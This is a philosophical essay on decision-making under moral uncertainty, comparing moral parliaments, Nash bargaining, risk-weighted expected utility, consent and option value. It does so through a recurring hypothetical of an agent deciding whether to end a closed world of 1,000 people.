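Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson think that none of these calculations determines what the agent ought to do. On their view, that depends on the agent's beliefs about the facts and on which moral theory is true, but not on how confident the agent is in each theory. If the Total View is true, the agent ought to keep a world with 50 terrible lives, even if it is almost certain that negative utilitarianism is true.

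Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse them from blame, and she thinks it doesn't. Weatherson objects to the motivation behind hedging between moral theories. In his view, a good person wants to help a friend or keep a promise, while someone who hedges seems to want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He thinks this is an unhealthy fixation on rightness itself.

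MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply to Weatherson that we can care both about things like suffering and promises and about whether we are acting wrongly. A person who cared about the former but not at all about the latter would also be missing something. They describe Jane, who would enjoy a vegetarian risotto just as much as foie gras and thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter. She loses nothing by choosing the risotto and avoids a possible wrong, so it seems that in some sense she should choose it, even if animal welfare turns out not to matter.

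Weatherson also raises a regress objection. If we need a rule for uncertainty about morality, we may also be uncertain about that rule, and then about the rule for choosing between such rules. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that nobody is uncertain at infinitely many levels, but they accept that any theory must include some rule that applies even to people who don't believe it. Weatherson could respond that if a rule about uncertainty can apply to people who don't believe it, it isn't obvious why the true moral theory can't do the same.

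I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. Jane's case makes it hard to deny that a choice can fit a person's moral beliefs well or badly, and an agent that doesn't know which theory is true can't use "follow the true one" as a guide. Harman could still be right about excuses. An agent certain of negative utilitarianism would maximise expected choiceworthiness by ending a closed world of 1,000 people in which one life is terrible, but its certainty would not excuse it for killing the other 999.

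## Moral parliaments and bargaining between theories

If the agent averages across theories, a theory with high enough stakes can determine the result however little the agent believes it. Nick Bostrom suggested another approach in *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?*, a January 2009 blog post about work he was doing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the agent does whatever the parliament decides.

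Bostrom's example is someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates can give way on most issues in return for support on the few that matter most to them. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom thought of the parliament as a metaphor. He thought it was probably not exactly right, and he had not fully worked it out.

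### Seats and votes

A parliament of 100 for the closed world would have 60 delegates for the Total View, 25 for the critical-level view and 15 for negative utilitarianism. With 50 terrible lives, the delegates would vote 60 to 40 to keep the world. But the Total View's delegates would win every simple majority vote, so they would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom's solution is to mislead the delegates into believing that chance will settle each vote, and that an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

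Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the same trick and call the imagined rule *proportional chances voting*. Under this rule every vote matters because it makes some option a little more likely, so a large party gains by offering small parties something they can accept.

Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts both, and 20% in an absolute rule against eating pork. Her favourite theory recommends the pork pie, and the option most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams. They think her parliament would probably choose the lentil curry, because few delegates would rank it first but none would strongly object to it.

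In the closed world, the agent can only keep the world or end it, so the delegates have nothing to trade. They vote for what they prefer, and the world survives. They would vote the same way if there were 90 terrible lives. On a single yes-or-no question, the parliament therefore does no better than the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right, regardless of the stakes.

### Multiplying the gains

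Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and use a formula from bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how parties share the gains from an agreement. Their model is a version of John Nash's solution. If *u*₁(*a*) is the value of option *a* on theory 1 and *p*₁ is the credence in that theory, the agent should choose the option that maximises

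[*u*₁(*a*) − *u*₁(*d*)]^*p*₁ × [*u*₂(*a*) − *u*₂(*d*)]^*p*₂ × … × [*u*ₙ(*a*) − *u*ₙ(*d*)]^*p*ₙ

Here *d* is the *disagreement point*, which in ordinary bargaining is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Each bracket is a theory's gain over that point, and we raise it to the power of the agent's credence in that theory. The agent may choose a lottery between options, but not anything worse than *d* according to any of the theories.

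The formula avoids two earlier problems. If we multiply negative utilitarianism's scores by 1,000, every option's product grows by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change and we don't need a common scale. If we split the Total View into three versions with 20% each, the powers still add up to 0.6, so it doesn't matter how we count theories.

Suppose the closed world has 50 terrible lives and the agent ends it with probability *q*. For the disagreement point, take the worst available score on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the "anti-utopia" point, and it need not correspond to any single outcome. On the Total View the worst outcome is the end of the world, so a lottery gains 4,500 × (1 − *q*). On the other two views the worst outcome is keeping it, so the gains are 1,500*q* and 5,000*q*. The product is

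[4,500(1 − *q*)]^0.6 × [1,500*q*]^0.25 × [5,000*q*]^0.15

The constants don't affect where the maximum lies, so we can maximize (1 − *q*)^0.6 × *q*^0.4. This product is zero if the agent is certain to keep the world or certain to end it, and it is highest when *q* is 0.4. The recommended choice is therefore a lottery with a 40% chance of ending the world, equal to the agent's credence that the world is worse than nothing.

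Other disagreement points give different answers.

| If the theories fail to agree | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Each gets its worst available score | Ends the world with probability 0.4 |
| A lottery, weighted by credence, picks one theory to decide | Ends the world with probability 0.4 |
| The world continues | Keeps the world |
| The world ends | Ends the world |

In the last two rows, the default gives one side a veto. If the world continues by default, the Total View's delegates refuse every other proposal, because anything else is worse on their view. If the world ends by default, the negative utilitarian delegates refuse every alternative for the same reason. Credences make no difference in either case, so 1% credence in negative utilitarianism would be enough to end the world if that were the default.

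Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recognise that, because the bargaining is only a metaphor, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. We have to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point, and see whether its results are acceptable. One of their suggestions is doing nothing, which here means the world continues. Many people will find that the natural default, because ending the world means killing everyone in it. But if we choose it for that reason, we give the distinction between killing and leaving people alone a decisive role before the bargaining starts, and a utilitarian delegate would object.

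With the anti-utopia point, the lottery's odds don't depend on the size of the stakes. If one life is terrible, only negative utilitarianism favours ending the world, and the formula gives a 15% chance of ending 999 good futures. The chance is 40% when between 37 and 90 lives are terrible, and 100% at 91, when all the delegates favour ending the world.

These scores give no weight to killing. If we include the earlier weight of 20 for each person killed, all three theories favour keeping a world with 50 terrible lives, and the delegates have nothing to bargain about until the number of terrible lives reaches 201.

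The formula also fails in what should be the easiest case. With no terrible lives and no weight on killing, negative utilitarianism is indifferent between keeping the world and ending it. Its gain, and therefore the whole product, is zero for every option, even though the other two views favour keeping the world. Greaves lists this as an open problem in the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. We could fix this case by leaving out any theory that is indifferent between all the options.

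### Drawing lots for a world

Under the lottery, the agent would risk killing 1,000 people even when it is 60% confident that their world is better than nothing. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a lottery can look fair in advance but much less appealing once an option that almost everyone rejected has won. For this reason, their delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, but the agent actually chooses the option with the most votes.

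Proportional chances voting protects minorities that would otherwise lose every vote. This is a good reason to use lotteries among people, who can reasonably complain if they never get their way. It is a weaker reason to use them among theories, since outvoting negative utilitarianism does not wrong it, and the people with a complaint would be those who died because of the lottery's result.

Repeating the lottery makes it worse, because the agent can draw again after keeping a world but not after ending it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021), a study of simple software agents trained to act on several moral theories at once, describes a "doomsday button" that only a theory with 0.1% credence favours pressing. Under any voting system that gives each theory a chance of deciding in proportion to its credence, the agent will sometimes press the button,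 and with enough draws it is practically certain to. After 1,000 draws the probability is about 63%. In the closed world, with a 40% chance of ending it on each draw, the probability of surviving even five draws is less than 8%.

The agent could draw once and keep to the result. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice, because different teams might build many agents, each with its own draw. Anyone who later changed their credences would also seem to need a new draw.

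Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a further objection, which applies even to a single draw. In their example, James can't decide between a charity for poor people and one for animals. If the value of a donation rises in proportion to its size, the formula ranks splitting his money according to his credences equally with giving it all to one charity chosen at random, using his credences as the odds. People who want to split a donation are rarely as happy to toss a coin for all of it. The formula depends only on each theory's expected score, so it can't distinguish a compromise from a gamble between extremes. In the closed world, the lottery gives both sides something in expectation, but one side gets nothing whatever the draw.

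### Adding a compromise

Suppose the agent could also reform the world. To simplify, treat the critical-level view and negative utilitarianism as one camp with 40% of the credence. Each camp's favourite outcome scores 1, its worst scores 0, and reform scores 0.7 for both camps. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use these scores in an abstract example.

| Option | Camp for keeping (60%) | Camp for ending (40%) | Product |
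|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery with a 40% chance of ending | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Reform | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Reform wins, and it would win as long as each camp had between 0.3 and 0.7 of the credence. The lottery gives each camp an expected score equal to its share of credence, so within that range both camps do at least as well from reform, which gives each of them 0.7. A camp with 0.8 of the credence would expect 0.8 from the lottery and would not settle for reform. The solution would then be a different lottery, with a two-thirds chance of reform and a one-third chance of the outcome that camp wants, whether that is keeping the world as it is or ending it.

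Newberry and Ord's delegates would reach the same compromise if they were split 60 to 40, because they believe the lottery will decide the outcome. If they knew that the majority would win, the larger group would have no reason to accept reform.

It takes some work to find a reform with these scores on the actual theories. In one such reform, 400 of the 1,000 lives never begin, the number of terrible lives falls to 15, and the other 585 people bear the cost, so that their futures average just under +8. This scores +3,150 on the Total View, −450 on the critical-level view and −1,500 on negative utilitarianism, which is 70% of the way from worst to best on each. If all 1,000 lives went ahead with the same totals of happiness and suffering, the critical-level score would fall to −2,850, worse than leaving the world alone. So a reform that satisfies negative utilitarians may not satisfy the critical-level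 party in their camp.

A reform that is better than the existing world on every theory raises a different problem. Suppose the agent can reduce the terrible lives from 50 to 15 without making anyone worse off. The scores are then +8,350, +2,350 and −1,500, and only the negative utilitarians would still rather end the world. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that an option every theory ranks below another shouldn't affect the choice. This sensible principle gives us a reason to ignore the unreformed world when we work out each theory's worst score. But then the only options left are reform and ending, and the formula again recommends a lottery, with a 15% chance of ending the world. If we instead count the unreformed world as the negative utilitarians' worst outcome, they gain so much from reform that the formula chooses it with certainty.

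Delegates may also fail to find a compromise that exists. Ecoffet and Lehman gave delegates for two theories budgets of votes and tested them on a runaway trolley. The agent could let it hit a large number of people, redirect it towards two others, or push a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism favoured the push and a rule-based theory favoured doing nothing, so redirecting was the natural compromise. But the delegate for the theory with more credence used its votes to impose its first choice, and redirecting almost never won. It won occasionally when the delegates had trained without knowing which opponent they would face. A system that made votes reflect each theory's actual preferences readily chose redirecting.

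A parliament with suitable rules is useful when there is an option most delegates can accept. When the only question is whether to end a world, the parliament can decide by majority vote, lottery or veto. Under each of these, how good or bad the world is matters only insofar as it determines which side each theory takes.

### When an unlikely theory gets its way

Bargaining gives an improbable theory much less influence than averaging does. In the earlier example, 1% credence in the lexical threshold view reduced the number of terrible lives needed to justify ending the world under expected choiceworthiness from 65 to 1. Under bargaining, with 50 terrible lives, the same credence raises the chance of ending the world from 40% to 40.6%.

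The protection isn't complete. Suppose theory 1 favours option *a*₁ and a much less likely theory 2 favours *a*₂. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the formula chooses *a*₂ outright if

*p*₂ / *p*₁ > [(*u*₁(*a*₁) − *u*₁(*a*₂)) / (*u*₁(*a*₂) − *u*₁(*d*))] × [(*u*₂(*a*₂) − *u*₂(*d*)) / (*u*₂(*a*₂) − *u*₂(*a*₁))]

The first fraction is small when failing to agree would be far worse on theory 1 than accepting *a*₂. The second stays close to 1 when failing to agree would be only slightly worse on theory 2 than accepting *a*₁. When both conditions hold, the likely theory's delegates badly need an agreement, so they have to give way.

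Suppose an agent with 99% credence in the Total View and 1% in negative utilitarianism faces a closed world with 50 terrible lives. If disagreement is exactly as bad as keeping the world on negative utilitarianism, the second fraction is 1. The first is then below 1/99 only if disagreement scores less than −445,500 on the Total View. But the worst possible closed world, with 1,000 terrible lives, scores −100,000. A closed world also scores badly on the Total View only if it contains a lot of suffering, which makes it bad on negative utilitarianism too. If the disagreement point is some version of the closed world, negative utilitarianism therefore needs at least 47% of the credence to prevail, unless disagreement means the end of the world, which gives it a veto.

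Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness. They don't count this as a clear advantage, because they aren't sure fanaticism is a mistake.

### One decision or several

A parliament can trade concessions only between issues it considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in utilitarianism, which slightly favours the killing and strongly favours spending the money on reducing extinction risk. Her other 50% is in common-sense morality, which strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

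If Jenny takes the two questions separately, the formula recommends tossing a coin for each. If she takes them together, it recommends letting the two die and giving the money to extinction risk, which follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory. On the paper's figures, this combination scores 9 on both theories, while the two coin tosses have an expected score of 0 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how choices are grouped the *problem of small worlds*, where a "small world" is a narrow description of a choice. Ideally we would consider every decision of a lifetime at once, but nobody can do that, and any narrower grouping seems arbitrary.

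Now give the agent power over two closed worlds, one with 40 terrible lives and one with 85.

| | Total View | Critical level of 6 | Negative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the world with 40 terrible lives | +5,600 | −400 | −4,000 |
| Keeping the world with 85 terrible lives | +650 | −5,350 | −8,500 |

If the parliament votes on each world separately, it keeps both. The bargaining formula gives each a 40% chance of ending. If the delegates consider both worlds together, they can agree to keep the first and end the second, which all three theories rank above the two 40% lotteries. Without a weight on killing, expected choiceworthiness also keeps the first world and ends the second, but it does so whether the worlds are considered together or separately. In a parliament, the thousand people in the second world would live if theirs were the only world on the agenda, but would die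 as part of a deal about people they have no connection with.

Separate votes can also contradict one another. Newberry and Ord imagine three theories with a third of the seats each. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so a parliament that compares the options two at a time cannot rank them consistently. Newberry and Ord think a defect of this kind is almost unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any approach to uncertainty about facts is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent in this way.

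In their 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness, at least in a version that adjusts each theory's scores to have a similar spread. Their main reasons were the small-worlds problem and the fact that the bargaining formula can treat coin tosses as compromises. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024), instead calls it an open question which approach is better.

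### A market instead of a parliament

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give the strongest defence of bargaining so far in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money according to her credences, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness would almost always mean giving everything to one cause. They model the bargaining on an ordinary market. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of Jane's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. If they can't agree, each spends its own share, and that outcome is the disagreement point.

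In their next case, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism. One representative would fund a fertility programme and the other would fund contraception, so their efforts would cancel out. Both see some value in mosquito nets that protect children from malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and nets, the scores are

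Total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*

Anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

Both scores are 0 if the money is split between fertility and contraception, and 3 if it all goes to nets. No other division gives a higher product of the two gains. So theories that disagree completely about whether there should be more people can still agree on how to spend a donation.

The account is less convincing when resources can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that you can stop only by pushing a man called George in front of it, which would save two strangers. You have 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. They propose giving each representative a lottery ticket, which leaves a 10% chance that you kill George. One of the three finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In their alternative, the representatives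 bargain as if the lottery were real, but you then take whichever option is most likely to win, so George lives. In the closed world, the first version gives the 40% lottery and the second keeps the world.

They also answer the small-worlds problem by suggesting that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now, so the grouping isn't arbitrary. Jenny should decide both of her questions at once because she easily can, but she doesn't have to decide her whole lifetime at once, since nobody can do that. This answer is reasonable for Jenny. But an agent with two closed worlds can also decide about both at once, so the same answer leads to the deal that ends the second world.

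The market raises another difficulty for the closed world. Jane's representatives can divide her fortune because it belongs to her, but the lives of 1,000 people don't belong to the agent, and it is hard to see how a 40% credence in a theory could give that theory a claim to any of them. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't discuss cases like this, and someone who accepts their account of donations could consistently reject it here.

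Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, an earlier and more informal defence, considers whether the stronger theory might overpower the weaker one. He thinks this would be rare because the theories share the agent's future money and time as well as present resources, so a theory that overrides the others now will lose their cooperation later. This makes sense for meals and donations, but if ending the world also ends the agent's opportunities to act, there is no later bargaining to deter the stronger theory.

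Plant also notes that bargaining may leave no room for learning. Suppose you have 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, and expect that more study would leave you evenly divided. The first theory's representative would gain from the study at the second's expense. Both are certain of their own theories, so neither has any interest in finding out which is right. Plant suggests adding some undecided representatives, which an agent considering something it can't undo would seem to need.

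### Whether delegates may threaten one another

In ordinary bargaining, a party can improve its position by making disagreement worse for the other side. A good threat would create a disagreement point that is terrible for the opponent and nearly harmless to the party making the threat, which is exactly Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition for an unlikely theory to prevail.

Some theories' delegates are much better placed to make threats than others. Suppose the agent could create worlds as well as end them. Delegates for the Total View could threaten to create a second closed world with 91 terrible lives. That would be only 10 points worse on the Total View, but 9,100 points worse on negative utilitarianism. The negative utilitarians can't reply with a threat that is so mild by their own theory, because the only way to make a world worse than nothing on the Total View is to add suffering.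 Ecoffet and Lehman raise a related worry about their vote budgets, that a theory might do well by creating situations in which its opponents have a great deal at stake and so use up their votes. They didn't test whether this happens.

There are good reasons to forbid threats. If a threat failed, the agent would have to carry it out and create a world full of suffering, which even the theory behind the threat ranks as worse than nothing. We are also free to forbid threats, because the delegates are imaginary and we set their rules. Newberry and Ord already keep the delegates ignorant of how the votes will be counted, and suggest that we could also remove their incentive to misreport their preferences.

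We would still have to say what counts as a threat. One workable rule is that when the delegates fail to agree, each may do only what its theory would recommend if there were nobody to influence. Proportional chances voting and the market both have disagreement points of this kind. The rule excludes the second world with 91 terrible lives, which the Total View would never recommend for its own sake. But it can't exclude the negative utilitarians' fallback, since their theory recommends ending the world even when there is nobody to influence. The rule is also available only because the agent controls all the delegates, and it would not control a real outside party.

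## Whether caution favours keeping or ending a world

If the agent ends the world by mistake, it can never undo the mistake, so many people would want it to be cautious. Caution can mean guarding against the worst outcome, avoiding irreversible acts, or distrusting a judgment that nobody else shares. The first can favour ending a world, because a world that continues may turn out terrible and an empty one can't. The other two usually favour keeping it.

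### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Suppose a world has a 70% chance of being worth +100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is +40, so by that standard an agent should keep it. But the agent might prefer an empty world, which is certain to be worth 0, to a 30% chance of disaster.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that permits this, called *risk-weighted expected utility*. We start with the worst outcome and add the improvement that each better outcome would bring, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. With two outcomes, the score is

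worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst)

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and the function *r* expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) is simply *p*, the score is the expected value. If the agent squares the probability, 0.7 becomes 0.49, and keeping the world scores

−100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2

These figures come from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024). The agent's beliefs and values haven't changed, but it now slightly prefers the empty world.

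Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, defends this kind of rule with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, by one species, but it seems perfectly rational for her to choose the first.

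Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that someone could reasonably be risk-averse enough to give the worse half of the possibilities about five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more. If *r* raises the probability to a power, that limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6.

| Exponent | Score for keeping the world | Chance of the good outcome needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
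| 1 (expected value) | +40 | 50% |
| 1.5 | +17 | 63% |
| 2 | −2 | 71% |
| 2.6 (roughly Buchak's limit) | −20 | 76% |
| No limit (maximin) | −100 | 100% |

When expected values are close, very little risk aversion can change the decision. In the earlier closed world with a 60% chance of 50 terrible lives and a 40% chance of 150, an exponent of 1.03 is enough to change it.

*Maximin*, in the last row, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Someone following it would end a world with a 99.9% chance of being wonderful and a 0.1% chance of being slightly worse than nothing, which few people would call prudent.

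We can also apply maximin to moral theories, if we put their scores on one scale. The size of the agent's credence in each theory then makes no difference. In the closed world, the agent would set the threshold where negative utilitarianism does, at one terrible life, or at 201 such lives if each killing has a weight of 20. If the agent has any credence in a weight of 485, ending the world could score −485,000. Keeping it can never score less than −106,000, so the agent would never end it. Maximin therefore favours ending the world only if we ignore the wrong of killing everyone in it, or give it little weight.

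### Two imaginary charities

Pettigrew challenges *longtermism*, the view that our most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve it. Longtermists usually argue from expected value. Pettigrew accepts, for the sake of argument, a version of the Total View that counts only human pleasure and pain, and describes four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

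| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with an exponent of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

He then imagines a choice between two charities. The Happy Future Fund would reduce the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, would raise it by the same amount. The other probabilities adjust in proportion. A donation to the Fund raises expected value by about a billion units, mostly because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one.

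With an exponent of 1.5, Buchak's rule favours the Quiet End Foundation. Someone with this attitude is only moderately risk-averse, and would consider an even chance of seeing 100 new birds or none about as good as seeing 35 for certain. But the rule shrinks a tiny chance of the best outcome far more than it enlarges a tiny chance of the worst, so the miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one.

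Pettigrew says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and he doesn't tell anyone to support such a charity. He hopes readers will think harder about risk without changing where they give.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. Someone with an exponent of 1.5 goes back to preferring the Fund if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable as its pleasure alone, though with an exponent of 1.6 even a factor of eight is not enough. Someone with an exponent of 1.5 also soon stops preferring the Foundation if each charity spends some of its money on improving the future in case humanity survives.

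Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that Pettigrew compares the wrong options. However risk-averse we are, it is better to shift probability from a long miserable future to a happy or middling one than to extinction. We could do this by working against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming, which would also help people alive now. They add that people are very unlikely to bring about extinction voluntarily. Realistic attempts to hasten it would probably involve violence, and would make a long miserable future more likely for anyone who survived. So even someone who accepts Pettigrew's values and attitude to risk has good reason not to act on his argument.

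This objection doesn't apply to the agent in the closed world, who can end that world painlessly and with certainty but can't improve it. That agent still has to decide how risk-averse to be.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Pettigrew thinks that even people who don't mind risk should be cautious on behalf of those who do. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous section, where they will all fall if the leader does. The leader can't consult the others, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back, although all eight care equally about the summit and about injury. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that when we risk harming people, we should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them.

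Buchak goes further, holding that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume it is the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew finds this too strong. He argues that a one-in-a-million chance that someone would object shouldn't decide what we do, and that a government may build nuclear power stations although some reasonable people think them too dangerous. But since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he thinks his weaker principle may still favour the Quiet End Foundation.

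Mogensen replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk doesn't lead to this conclusion. He imagines drawing one of 100 tickets to decide the well-being of two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. Both square their probabilities, as in the first example. The table gives Afryea's well-being first. Under option A, each also gets a tiny bonus.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
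| Option A | 2 and 0 | 5 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Option B | 2 and 0 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 0 |

Both prefer B, which gives Afryea 2 for certain and gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of 5 instead of an 11% chance of 2. But because of the bonus, the total is slightly higher under A whichever ticket we draw. We should choose B if we respect how these two feel about risk, but A if we apply Buchak's rule to the total, as Pettigrew does for the four futures.

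Pettigrew discusses a similar conflict and attributes it to people's different attitudes to risk. That can't be the whole explanation, since Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude.

To respect people's attitudes to risk, then, we would have to calculate a risk-weighted score for each person and combine the scores. This fails when the choice affects who exists, because we can't calculate a score for someone who has no level of well-being in some possible futures. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen concludes that no known way of combining the scores both respects people's attitudes in ordinary cases and works when the population varies.

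Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find another problem with consulting people who don't exist yet. Suppose you can have a child in your twenties who will grow up timid and has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or you can wait until your thirties and have a different child, who will grow up bold and is sure to have a satisfied life. The timid child's attitude to risk would favour having waited for the safer life, while the bold child's would favour the gamble. So whichever child you have, that child's attitude implies that you should have had the other.

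In the closed world, the agent could ask the 1,000 people whether they want to take the risk of living on. Those whose futures will probably be good might gladly take it. If so, it would be strange to justify killing them by appealing to their own caution.

Mogensen also doubts that risk aversion favours extinction. Pettigrew counts only human well-being, so human extinction appears to carry no risk. But if other animals count, or if another technological species or an artificial intelligence might take our place, extinction is risky too.

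The recommendations of Buchak's rule can also depend on events that the choice can't affect. In the example of the world with a 70% chance of +100, suppose the agent also thinks there is life elsewhere that it can't affect, with a 20% chance of being worth −1,000, a 60% chance of 0 and a 20% chance of +1,000. If the agent squares its probabilities, ending its own world now scores −320 and keeping it scores about −298. The agent should therefore keep its world, although nothing about that world has changed. Mogensen shows that, in Pettigrew's model, enough uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe makes survival preferable even with an exponent of 21. This removes the case for extinction, but it makes the decision about one planet depend on guesses about distant ones, which some people will take as a reason to reject Buchak's rule.

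### Risks that nobody agreed to

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think there is a simpler reason for the climbers to turn back. If the leader goes on, she exposes people to serious harm they haven't agreed to. The same reason explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has consented, without asking how the patient feels about risk in general. It also explains why you may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since losing a raffle does the friend no harm.

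In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) asks what consent implies for the long-term future. He thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing someone to extreme suffering without their consent when somebody else benefits, and harder still if the benefit is *pure*, meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, we may drive a little too fast, slightly endangering pedestrians, to get an injured person to hospital and spare them chronic pain, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense.

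Knutsson argues that a project such as settling space to create vast numbers of happy people has all of these features. Future people can't consent. They also don't each face a gamble between a good life and a terrible one, because a terrible future would probably contain different people from a happy one. If the future turned out to be terrible, its victims would have borne the risk for the benefit of people who never exist. He concludes that we should generally prevent extinction only in ways that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

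His argument gives much less support to ending a world that already exists. The 50 people with terrible futures in the closed world may never have agreed to them, but the other 950 haven't agreed to die, and ending the world would certainly kill them. Knutsson counts an early death as a disaster for the person who dies, and says that billions of deaths would be billions of such disasters. He also suggests that some omissions, such as not having a child, may not count as imposing a risk, though he doesn't rely on this. If he is right, someone who creates a closed world imposes its terrible lives on people, but someone who leaves one alone may not. Concern for consent would then count against both creating and destroying such a world.

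### Waiting to find out

Ending a world is irreversible, whereas an agent that keeps it can usually still end it later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*.

Suppose a world has a 40% chance of being worth +100 and a 60% chance of being worth −90. Keeping it for good has an expected value of −14, so an agent who had to decide once and for all would end it and score 0. But suppose the agent can find out which kind of world it is, at a cost of 5. It will then keep a good world and end a bad one:

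0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 − 5 = 35

Waiting is much better than ending the world now, even though the world is probably bad.

Even if the inquiry gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever kind of world it is, waiting scores about 16. Waiting is worse than ending the world at once only if the inquiry is right less than about 63% of the time.

The agent could also wait to learn more about morality. With 50 terrible lives, and the same credences and common scale as before, keeping the closed world scores +1,575. If the agent could first find out which theory was true, the score would rise to +2,700, because the agent would end the world if the critical-level view or negative utilitarianism turned out to be correct. But if each killing has a weight of 20, the three theories already agree, so finding out would not change the agent's decision.

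The argument assumes that the agent will still be able to end the world if it turns out to be bad. Let *q* be the probability that it loses this power in a bad world. Waiting then scores

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × *q* × 90 − 5 = 35 − 54*q*

This is better than ending the world now unless *q* is above about 0.65.

Risk aversion makes waiting much less attractive. An agent that squares its probabilities prefers to wait only if *q* is below about 0.1. An agent that follows maximin would not wait even if *q* were zero, because waiting for the inquiry loses 5 and ending the world loses nothing.

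Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a stranger result, in which Buchak's rule favours ending one world now over waiting for a chance to end two, even though ending both would score higher. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, with a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth +100 each, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. A civilisation on one of them squares its probabilities, so it finds even one planet too risky and will end itself sooner or later. If it waits, there is an even chance that it will develop the means to end life on the other planet too. Ending both would score 0 and ending only itself now scores −2, but waiting scores −15.5. Waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, and under Buchak's rule this takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a serious reason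 to reject the rule.

### Whether anyone would use the option

Some people argue that option value gives us a reason to reduce the risk of human extinction even if we doubt that the future will be good. They say our descendants will know more than we do and can still choose extinction if they conclude that it would be better. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people in a terrible future are unlikely to have either the power to end it or the wish to. If they could reflect carefully and act together for the common good, their world would probably not be terrible.

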